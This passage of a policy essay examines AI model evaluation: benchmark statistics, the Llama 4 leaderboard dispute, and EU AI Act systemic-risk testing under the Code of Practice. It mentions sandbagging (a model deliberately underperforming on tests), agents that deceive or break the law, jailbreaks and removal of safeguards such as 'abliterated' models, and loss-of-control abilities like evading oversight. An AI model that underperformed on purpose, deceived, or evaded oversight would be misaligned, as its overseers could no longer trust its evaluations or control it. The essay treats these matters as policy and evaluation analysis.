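Evaluators can measure how well a model writes tailored, persuasive emails, and Narayanan and Kapoor found in small tests that models could do this for phishing. But evaluators can't tell from the text how many of the emails will be used for fraud. If a user asks for a message that impersonates a bank to obtain passwords, the model has enough context to refuse, but a more careful criminal will ask for a payment reminder, which doesn't reveal the fraud. Email filters, lists of malicious websites and browser protections work whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts the model can also review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which is easier than judging each one as it arrives. The sceptics are right about this case, and O'Keefe's reply allows for it. The fraudster is primarily responsible for the harm, but Narayanan and Kapoor also want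 anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

Some content, such as sexual images of children, is illegal in any context. Here *q* is effectively 1, because no request is legitimate. Evaluators can judge the output without knowing who asked for it, and the developer can reduce the risk by training the model to refuse. Both sides accept a model-level answer in this case. It is also fairly clear that the person who asks is responsible, as is a developer who neglected the safeguard. Copyrighted text fits this exception less well than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because reproducing it can be lawful under a licence or as a short quotation.

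In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about creating pathogens was already online, and that the hard parts of making and using a biological weapon were getting materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. They added that most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of giving no help.

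A refusal can be worthwhile without certainty, though. Take a narrow type of request, such as detailed instructions for making a dangerous virus spread more easily. Suppose one in 100,000 of these requests comes from a would-be attacker, and refusal prevents half the harm expected from that attacker. By the inequality above, refusing everyone is worthwhile if the full expected harm is more than about 200,000 times the harm of turning away a legitimate researcher. This is plausible for a weapon that could start a pandemic, even allowing for the many attackers who would fail anyway, but not for an email.

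The claim that models only repeat available information is also less credible than it was. The models that beat the median expert on OpenAI's virology questions were troubleshooting experiments, which is closer to practical know-how than to looking things up. But a written test doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may lower some information barriers, but still favour defences at later steps, such as better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of dangerous materials. They argue that restricting the best models gains a few months at most before models with public weights catch up. They also write that good evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Here it makes sense to measure the ability in the model and to reduce the risk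 both in the model and at later steps. Responsibility should probably be shared too, because a developer that knows about the ability and doesn't guard against it has left out a precaution, as has a supplier that skips its screening.

A model can give a wrong medicine dose without anyone intending harm. Evaluators can measure how often a model gives the wrong dose for a fully described patient, and this error rate doesn't depend on whether clinicians catch the errors. How many patients are harmed does depend on that, and so on the product and the clinic. If the model is wrong once in 100 answers and clinicians catch nine errors in ten, one answer in 1,000 leads to a wrong dose. Suppose a better model is wrong only once in 200 answers, but clinicians trust it more and catch only half of its errors. One answer in 400 then leads to a wrong dose, so the product is more dangerous even though the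 model is more accurate.

Even without an attacker, a model that lacks context can suggest the wrong dose, because the right one may depend on the patient's weight or kidney function. The developer can make the model more accurate, the firm that builds the product can require those details and block doses outside a safe range, and the clinic can give staff time to check. People could easily blame the clinician for every error that still gets through. Singhal cites Madeleine Elish's term for this, a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. A fairer division of blame would depend on what each party knew and could have changed.

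### Where a model-level answer makes sense

The clearest candidates for model-level safety are outputs that are harmful in anyone's hands, and narrow kinds of help so dangerous that refusing many honest users is justified. For other dangerous abilities, a model-level test can serve as a warning even if refusals would do little good. Narayanan and Kapoor want red-teamers to look for new things attackers could do with the best models, so that defenders can prepare. They would give this work to outsiders, because a developer that builds a powerful attack may discover a danger it can't remove. EU law also attaches systemic risk to the model because it can spread through many products, although software added later can increase what the model can do.

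Another good reason to test models is that many products can inherit the same fault, such as sycophancy or a false medical fact. Singhal warns that one skewed instruction to the people who rank a model's outputs can affect every deployment, unless something downstream catches the problem. Singhal presents this as a danger of relying on a single model's judgement, but it also means that a developer who finds the fault early can fix it for everyone.

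A model's own tendency to deceive people or break the law when it acts as an agent is also a safety property of the model, because the harm doesn't depend on a user's hidden purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor would still put the main defences downstream, in secure infrastructure and limits on what an agent can do. Their argument is about how to reduce the risk, and it is compatible with measuring the tendency in the model.

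The model matters more when a developer publishes its weights. The developer can't suspend accounts or monitor requests when the model runs on other people's computers, so training and the decision to publish are its main chances to reduce misuse. Other people can remove the trained refusals, as the makers of the "abliterated" models did, so the most important test before publication measures what the model can do without them.

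## Choosing between models

The firm building the hiring tool can pick a model without settling whether safety is a property of models. It only has to find out which of the available models would do the job best. The answer is a comparative claim, which is easier for a test to support than the absolute claims found in certificates, such as "this model ranks applicants accurately enough to use".

### Why an order is easier to establish than a level

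A model's score on a test is roughly

score = ability + error that affects every model + error that affects only this model + chance.

Subtracting one model's score from another's removes any error that affects both equally. Suppose three models answer the same 500 questions and score 82%, 80% and 74%, but the answer key is wrong on 25 questions that all three answered correctly. They should have scored 87%, 85% and 79%. A buyer comparing the models would still see the correct order and gaps, but a certifier with a pass mark of 85% would reject all three, two of them wrongly.

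Chance doesn't cancel in the same way. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are two models' scores, the standard error of the difference between them is about

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/500 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/500).

For the models at 82% and 80%, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 percentage points. Their 2-point gap is only 0.8 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 42% of the time. The 8-point gap between the models at 82% and 74% is about 3 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance in about one in 500 comparisons of equally good models. The buyer can drop the model at 74% but has no good reason yet to prefer the model at 82% to the one at 80%. Telling those two apart would take about 3,000 questions.

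The formula treats the models as if they had answered different questions, so it is usually too cautious. A buyer who can see the individual answers can look only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the higher-scoring model got 30 of these right and the other got 20, the lead of 10 is 1.4 standard errors (10/√50), which is still weak evidence that it is better. If the split is 15 to 5, the same lead is 2.2 standard errors. The totals are 82% and 80% in both cases, so the individual answers are worth asking for.

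An error that affects every model can still ruin a comparison. Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded the harshest of their five safety scorers when they ranked the models, because a scorer that fails almost everything can't separate good models from bad ones.

### When the order depends on the test

Even with the other four scorers, the rankings were steady only for the safest and least safe models. A buyer could use any of these tests to avoid the least safe models, but would struggle to choose between those in the middle. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest using at least two benchmarks for claims about malware, illegal activity and financial advice.

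Comparisons are less reliable when each score comes from a different setup. If a buyer copies numbers from three companies' launch announcements, the differences may come from token budgets or prompts rather than the models. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to a public database of test results, warns that "Model A beats Model B" is often an invalid claim for this reason. Only about 3% of the scores in the database come with complete documentation of the setup, so a buyer usually can't check whether the setups match.

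### Llama 4 in the chatbot ranking

A comparison also fails if the tested model differs from the one on sale. The best-known case involves Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators, who later renamed the site LMArena and then Arena, turn the votes into a public ranking.

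In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with public weights, and advertised its second place in the ranking. However, a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", had earned that place, and people could not download it. The ranking's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and they published more than 2,000 of its contests. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

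The operators then tested the released version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that it finished below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quoted a user who had found it in 32nd place. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. So the released model was decent, but a buyer who relied on the second-place ranking would have expected a much better one.

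Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experimented with all kinds of versions. Heise also notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta did not mention what a buyer most needed to know, which was that the result didn't apply to the free download.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

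Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader criticism of the ranking. It combined several sources of data covering 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer contests than its commercial rivals.

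Their main finding was that some companies tested many versions of a model anonymously and published only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, all tested shortly before Llama 4 was released, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified the makers by asking the anonymous models several times which company they came from, a method TechCrunch said isn't foolproof.

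Testing many versions raises the best score even if all the versions are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. To show this, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

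Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the 17-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors, hardly more than the gap between 82% and 80% in the example above. This is a reason for readers not to trust small differences in rank, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that may enter twice and keep the better score gains an advantage from the noise over a company that enters once.

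If *N* equally good versions each get a score with standard error *s*, the highest score will on average be too high by about 0.6*s* for two versions, 1.5*s* for 10 and 2*s* for 27. In the experiment with identical copies, *s* was about 11 points, so the best of 27 would gain about 22 points by luck. On the ranking's scale, that corresponds to winning about 53% of votes against an equally good model. The paper's simulations gave larger gains, but it reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The operators objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in.

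New votes remove the luck, as the operators say. Any real difference between versions remains, which the operators consider acceptable because a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. This is a fair defence if the company then sells that model, but the winner is still only the best at pleasing the people who vote on this site.

Those people are not a representative sample of anyone's customers. They include a disproportionate number of software developers. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out many long documents. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of 33,000 published prompts that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

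The prompts also repeat themselves, which helps companies that have seen earlier ones. In 197,217 conversations that reached Cohere's models, about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or close to it. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% turned up again word for word in January. Companies did not have equal access to this material. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights received 29.7% between them. (The operators countered that open models had 40.9%. Their figure seems to include fully open-source models, which the study counted separately at 8.9%, so the two sides are only about two points apart.)

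To test whether such data helps, the researchers trained the same small model three times, changing only the share of training examples from the site. They tested each version on ArenaHard, where GPT-4o judged the answers to 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from the site | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
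|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge scores stayed flat or fell slightly. A buyer who saw only the win rates would think the last model was far better than the first. The operators correctly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the experiment can't show how far a model would climb in the real ranking. It does show that training on questions like those in a test can produce a large gain on that test and none on another, and a buyer's own work may not resemble either test.

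### The ranking after the dispute

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and the operators have adopted some of them. Under the rules LMArena (2025) published in May 2025, if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, its model's score was provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), are stricter. Any model that a company tested anonymously before release now gets a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes.

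| What the study recommended | Rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Results for unreleased versions go privately to the company |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Companies may test several versions, with no stated number |
| Retire equal shares of commercial and open models | No such quota |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
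| List every retired model | Public list |

Arena's rules also address the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score for a model shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Arena has become less open in one respect. In the 2025 rules, its operators promised that from July of that year they would publish all the votes behind the ranking, so that anyone could reproduce it. In the 2026 rules, they promise only a fraction of the data. They still claim that anyone can audit the ranking, but an outsider with part of the votes can check the method more easily than the result.

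The ranking has also become a large business. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), since September 2025 Arena has sold AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. The same article reports that by June 2026 this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cited their rankings when they launched models. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that in October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion and it released an "Alignment Index" meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. Arena now earns money from companies whose products it ranks. This doesn't show that paying customers get better ranks, but a buyer should treat Arena as a commercial supplier of evidence, not as the academic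 project it used to be.

### What EU law makes the seller disclose

A buyer in the EU has another source of information, because the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to inform firms that want to build on it. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that these firms need to understand the model to build it into their products and to meet their own legal duties.

*Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires two sets of documents. The first, under paragraph 1(a), is technical documentation that includes the results of the model's evaluation. The provider must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities. The second, under paragraph 1(b), is for downstream providers, such as the firm with the hiring tool. It must give the firm "a good understanding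 of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable the firm to comply with the Act. The model's provider can still protect its trade secrets.

European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents of the second set:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system that can include it, and the provider's acceptable use policy
- the release date, methods of distribution, licence, architecture and number of parameters
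- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools, software versions and instructions a firm needs to build the model into a system
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable

The list does not include test scores, so a provider could supply every item without telling the firm how often the model makes mistakes. The general duty to explain capabilities and limitations may require more than the list, but it doesn't explicitly require a number or the conditions of the test. The information about training data could help a firm judge whether a benchmark had leaked into that data, but a description of the data's types and origins will rarely be enough to tell.

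The Code of Practice follows the same division. Its *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as meant for downstream providers, the AI Office or national authorities. Companies should give downstream providers their items without being asked, while the authorities have to request theirs. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information on the architecture and use, are exempt from providing either set of documents unless the model has systemic risk. A firm that builds on a smaller open model may therefore get only what the model's makers choose to publish, although it can run the model itself.

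Most buyers would do well to ask for more information than the legal minimum before signing. The hiring firm could request results on tasks like its own and the model's answers to individual questions. It could also ask exactly which version was tested, how the test was set up, and who or what graded the answers.

### From a long list to a tested system

Suppose the hiring firm starts with twelve models. It should first check the requirements that a high score can't offset. The model has to handle the languages applicants write in, accept a long CV, cost little enough to run on thousands of applications, and have a licence and use policy that allow recruitment. Much of this information is in the Annex XII documents. These checks might leave five models.

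A minimum safety score needs more care, because the firm is then measuring each model against a fixed threshold, not just against the other models. If the firm requires a model to give unsafe answers less than 20% of the time, which models pass may depend on the scorer it uses. The firm can reasonably use such a test to reject a model that does far worse than the rest under the same conditions, but it can't treat the remaining models as safe.

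To make a shortlist, the firm should look for tests close to the work, such as extracting facts from long documents or following a detailed marking scheme, and compare only scores from the same setup. It should keep every model within about two standard errors of the leader. In the example with 500 questions, it would keep both the model that scored 82% and the one that scored 80%. It should also check who ran the tests. In one record that EvalEval uses as an illustration, 31% of a leading model's results came from its own developer, but in some categories all of them did.

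Public authorities face an extra temptation to rely on small score differences, because many award contracts by adding up points. If a tender gives points in proportion to a benchmark score and the bids are otherwise equal, a model with 82% will beat one with 80%, even though the test isn't precise enough to distinguish them. It would be fairer to put both in the same band and decide on price or a trial. EvalEval similarly advises that officials can responsibly report how much of a model's record is fully documented and how much comes from independent testers, but not that the model "is the safest".

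The last step is to compare the two or three finalists in the hiring tool itself. General scores can't replace this, since the tool's instructions, the applications and the recruiters all affect the result. The firm could run every finalist on several hundred past applications that experienced recruiters have already assessed and that have never been online. It should spend equal effort on adapting the instructions to each model, because instructions written for one model will probably favour it. It should also record the exact version of each model, so that it buys the version it tested.

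The winner's score will tend to be a little too high, for the same reason that the best of 27 private versions looks better than it is. The firm should test the winner and the runner-up on new applications before quoting the score to a customer. If the lead disappears, it can choose the cheaper model.

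## Systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models in the EU

The firm that chose a model for its hiring tool is responsible for that tool. If the model is among the most advanced, the EU AI Act requires its provider, the company that trained it, to look for and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyber-attacks, whatever other firms build on the model.

### Why the duty attaches to the model

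The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, give most of the reasoning. The European Commission's *Recital 111* attributes systemic risks to particularly high capabilities, so the Act's systemic-risk rules cover models with those capabilities. A model that can find unknown flaws in software can do so whether it runs in a chatbot, a coding agent or a criminal's own script. The European Commission's *Recital 110* also attributes the risks to the model's tools, its autonomy, how the provider releases it and how easily people can remove its guardrails. The Naptime project showed with GPT-4 Turbo that part of what looks like a model's capability comes from the software around it.

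Many products also use the same model, so the provider can fix a shared fault once, and regulators don't have to find it separately in each product. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the duties apply whether the provider supplies the model on its own or inside a product. However, the same model can pose different risks in different products. A model that can write attack code does little harm in a spelling checker, but could do a great deal in an agent with an internet connection. Fixing the model also affects every user, including security firms that need attack code to test their clients' defences.

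A product maker sees only its own users, so an attacker who splits a job between five products may look harmless in each. Only a provider that hosts the model behind all five could connect the requests. The provider doesn't see everything either, and the Code of Practice requires it to document how other software uses the model only as far as it knows. Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand a model's capabilities better after its release, when deployers work with it.

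The provider is the company best able to act. It has the version of the model without safeguards, the staff to test it, and the power to delay or limit its release. But it loses much of that power once the weights are public. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a firm that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The provider also makes money from releasing the model, so it has a financial reason not to hold it back.

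These are good reasons to include product information in a model's assessment and to have outsiders check that assessment. They are weaker reasons to move the duty to product makers, who usually can't test the version without safeguards and have no say over its release.

### Which models count

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also classify a model this way by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes, without requiring a test, that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

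A common rule of thumb estimates the computation as

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Recital 111 also counts the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. If these took another 1.5 × 10^24 operations, the total would exceed the threshold.

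The compute threshold is convenient because companies allocate computing power well in advance, according to *Recital 112* (in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A company can therefore know that a model will cross the threshold before there is a finished model to test. But computation only approximates capability. A more efficient training method could produce an equally capable model with less computation, so the Commission has to update the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary.

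*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, but it has to prove this. Low test scores might support the argument if the provider tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as having systemic risk.

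The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Its criteria include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, so a model's classification can depend partly on how people use it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

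### The four duties and the status of the Code

The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55* lists four duties for the providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber-attacks. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or what score would be too high. The Code of Practice supplies a procedure but doesn't set scores either.

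Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's first objective that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Under Article 55, regulators presume that a provider complies only if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. This "presumption of conformity" does not extend to the Code, although CSET (2025) wrote that it does. Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that they do not comply. A provider that uses neither the Code nor a standard has to show the Commission in some other adequate way that it complies.

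### Cyber offence, from scenario to test

Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at writing and running code. It plans to offer the model through an API and in its own coding agent. Under the Code, the company must always assess four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents. The Code (Samwald et al.) defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them much easier to carry out or much more damaging.

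The company begins by writing scenarios, such as one in which a criminal group with modest skills uses the model to find an unknown flaw in a popular open-source program, then attacks the hospitals that run it. The company also gathers information from outside its model tests, such as records of past attacks, expert interviews and the abilities of rival models. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, releasing this one may add less risk.

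It then has to choose its evaluations. The Code lists methods ranging from question sets to red-teaming and uplift studies, and requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough. EU law addresses this kind of problem with the general principle of proportionality, which *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies to model tests. Mougan and Morlock work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

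A proportionate requirement is suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues consider an evaluation suitable if it gives enough information about the risk, which they judge by whether the test is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk, and rigorous. It is necessary if every less burdensome test would be less effective. It is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the value of the information. A regulator should also consider the company's size and how risky the model already appears to be.

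They illustrate this with a scenario much like the one above, and compare three existing tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Burden | What the result is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after being shown the relevant code | Low | Screening: failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of risk |
| BountyBench | Complete a wider range of tasks in conditions closer to experts' work | Higher, with several systems to set up | Measuring gradual progress and finding where the model fails |
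| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws | Apparently the highest | More confidence in the estimate |

Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require the least burdensome test first, and the others only if there are signs of higher risk. This makes sense, because a model that can't exploit a flaw it has been shown is unlikely to find one by itself. But the company shouldn't reduce its effort on elicitation, because this test, run with basic software, could have cleared GPT-4 Turbo before Naptime brought out its abilities. Mougan and colleagues give no figures for the burden or value of each test, and they concede that choosing between the tests requires a normative judgement.

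### Elicitation, rigour and the systems around the model

Appendix 3 of the Code requires these evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A company can show these by using large samples, repeating tests under different conditions, recording how the test environment differs from the real world, and letting others reproduce the results. It must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. The Code also requires evaluators to elicit a model's capabilities as well as likely misusers could, so the evaluators' prompts, tools and computing power must be at least as good as those of, for example, a criminal group.

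Elicitation must also match the setting in which people are likely to use the model. This applies recital (b) of the Code, which asks companies to consider the reasonably foreseeable system architecture, software and computing power, even though the chapter covers only models. Samwald and colleagues give the reason that these factors change the model's effects and can weaken its safeguards.

The company in the example should therefore test the model with the tools of its planned coding agent. It should also consider software that other firms use with similar models, if it knows about that software and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. It doesn't have to evaluate the hiring tool as a product. It is still testing a model, but in a realistic setup. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" weakens the requirement, because a company that knows little about its customers will foresee less.

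The Code requires evaluators to have relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years of work in the field. They also need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power, and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also run tests, with adequate access of the same kind, and the company may not store or analyse their inputs and outputs without permission. A company that can't find qualified outside evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, can proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

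### Testing with and without safeguards

Evaluators need the version without safeguards because a model that seems safe may either lack a dangerous ability or have it and refuse to use it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that leading companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. Their methods also varied, and their published results were often too vague to guide policy.

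*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by the same researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested four older models to show why both results matter. On questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other models with less than 15%.

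The knowledge test alone would put o1 in the same group as GPT-4o, and the refusal test alone would put it with Gemini. With both results, a regulator can see that o1 is much safer than GPT-4o as long as its safeguards work, but may be about as dangerous if someone steals its weights or gets past its refusals. The study is only a demonstration. The researchers didn't have versions of the models without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal, and they chose their risk thresholds, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, arbitrarily.

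The Code now requires companies to compare a model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when its capabilities are fully elicited. The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly companies must test it, including by trying to jailbreak the model and trying to remove the safeguard through further training.

### From a score to a decision

A test score is not yet a risk estimate, because the Code defines the estimate in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Companies can express it in words, as a matrix or in numbers. The Code doesn't prescribe a formula, but for the hospital scenario a company could estimate the extra damage per year as

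attempted attacks × increase in success rate × share that safeguards miss × damage per success.

Suppose criminals would attempt 200 attacks a year with the model, which would raise their success rate from 1% to 3%. If safeguards miss 20% of these attempts and each successful attack does €50 million of damage, the extra damage is

200 × 0.02 × 0.2 × €50 million = €40 million.

If the safeguards instead miss half of the attempts, the estimate rises to €100 million, although the model's score on a capability test is the same. That score helps to estimate only the increase in the success rate, and only if the company knows how well attackers do without the model. The other figures have to come from crime records, tests of the safeguards and studies of past damage. All of them are uncertain, so a total without a range would be misleading.

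The company must also compare the model with risk tiers it defined in advance. For cyber offence, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company must include a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail.

For example, a tier might begin when a model can exploit unknown flaws in 20% of test programs without expert help. The company's model scores 14%, but its score was still rising when the computing budget ran out. If the company thinks a determined group could raise that score by half, it should plan for 21% and treat the model as having reached the tier. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't say how large.

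A company may still be able to release a model that reaches a tier. Its safety framework must describe the protections required at each tier, which might include monitoring requests, limiting access to vetted users or keeping the weights private. After adding them, the company assesses the risks again. It can proceed only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

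The company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET argues that setting the limits beforehand stops companies from adjusting them to suit a launch. This is only partly true, because a company can update its framework if it records what it changed and why. However, it must finalise the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

The company sets out its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office. According to Samwald and colleagues, the company must justify why the risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also explain who influenced the decision, including any outside evaluators, give all the relevant test results, and describe how evaluators elicited and scored them.

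The company must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a fault affected 10% of the test runs, it would not appear in any of five samples 59% of the time (0.9^5), so the AI Office's ability to ask for more is important.

Companies normally send the AI Office the report by the day of release, but sometimes they can send it up to 15 business days later if they have provided an interim version. The Code doesn't require the Office to approve a model before release. Companies have to publish at most a summary of the report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They continue the assessment after release and may have to update the report based on the results of monitoring.

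### When a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

Test scores matter more directly under another of the Code's rules. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the company can release it without independent outside evaluations or a published summary of the Model Report, and some duties after release are lighter. The company must still carry out its own full risk assessment.

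The reference model must have completed that process or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must know the model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Accepting older models loosens the requirement little, because they are now well behind the best and few advanced new models will score as low.

Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for the new model. The company must foresee no materially different risk scenario. The model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also know of no other difference, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. Benchmarks can support these comparisons between models better than they can support absolute claims, but equal scores can still be misleading.

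Take a new model that matches the reference model's score of 40% on 200 cybersecurity tasks but costs a twentieth as much to run. For the price of one attempt with the old model, an attacker can make 20 with the new one. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of breaking into a target, the chance of at least one success rises from 2% to

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

The two models have equal benchmark scores, but the new one is much riskier. The Code lists scalability as a source of systemic risk, so the company should conclude that the new model fails the other two conditions. But those conditions depend on what the company foresees and knows, so a company that looked only at the scores could grant itself the exemption, at least until the AI Office read its justification.

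The scores may also fail to show a real difference in ability. With 200 tasks and scores near 40%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 percentage points, so a model whose true score is 5 points higher would tie or trail the reference model about 15% of the time. Requiring ties or lower scores on each of four independent benchmarks of this size would reduce the chance of missing such an improvement to about one in 1,800. Real benchmarks overlap, so the actual chance is higher. Quick tests can also all miss the same ability, for example because they use small token budgets like those on which every model failed AISI's simulated network attack.

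### What the usual benchmarks cover

The rule works only if the benchmarks test the right abilities. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to see which of the Code's capabilities and propensities the questions tested. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the questions, after checking it against human experts on a sample of 597, and then grouped the results by risk.

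| Risk | Questions counted as relevant | Questions on the most direct abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 (88.2%) | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 (1.7%) | 17 on knowledge of such threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 (0.8%) | 31 on offensive cyber abilities |
| Loss of control | 844 (0.4%) | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

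The high figure for manipulation is misleading. It comes almost entirely from questions about false statements and bias, with wrong answers on a general knowledge test counted as false statements. A model could do well on most of these questions and still be very good at manipulating people.

The low figures also need careful interpretation. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and the specialist tests that companies commission from groups such as METR. A general knowledge test can't be expected to show whether a model can copy itself. The study covered only six benchmarks, although Caban later cited it as finding no coverage of loss-of-control abilities in "the entire public benchmark corpus". The number of questions is also a crude measure, because one long hacking task can be more informative than 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The study does support its narrower conclusion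 that a company can't meet its systemic-risk duties with the usual public benchmarks alone.

### Letter grades for systemic risk

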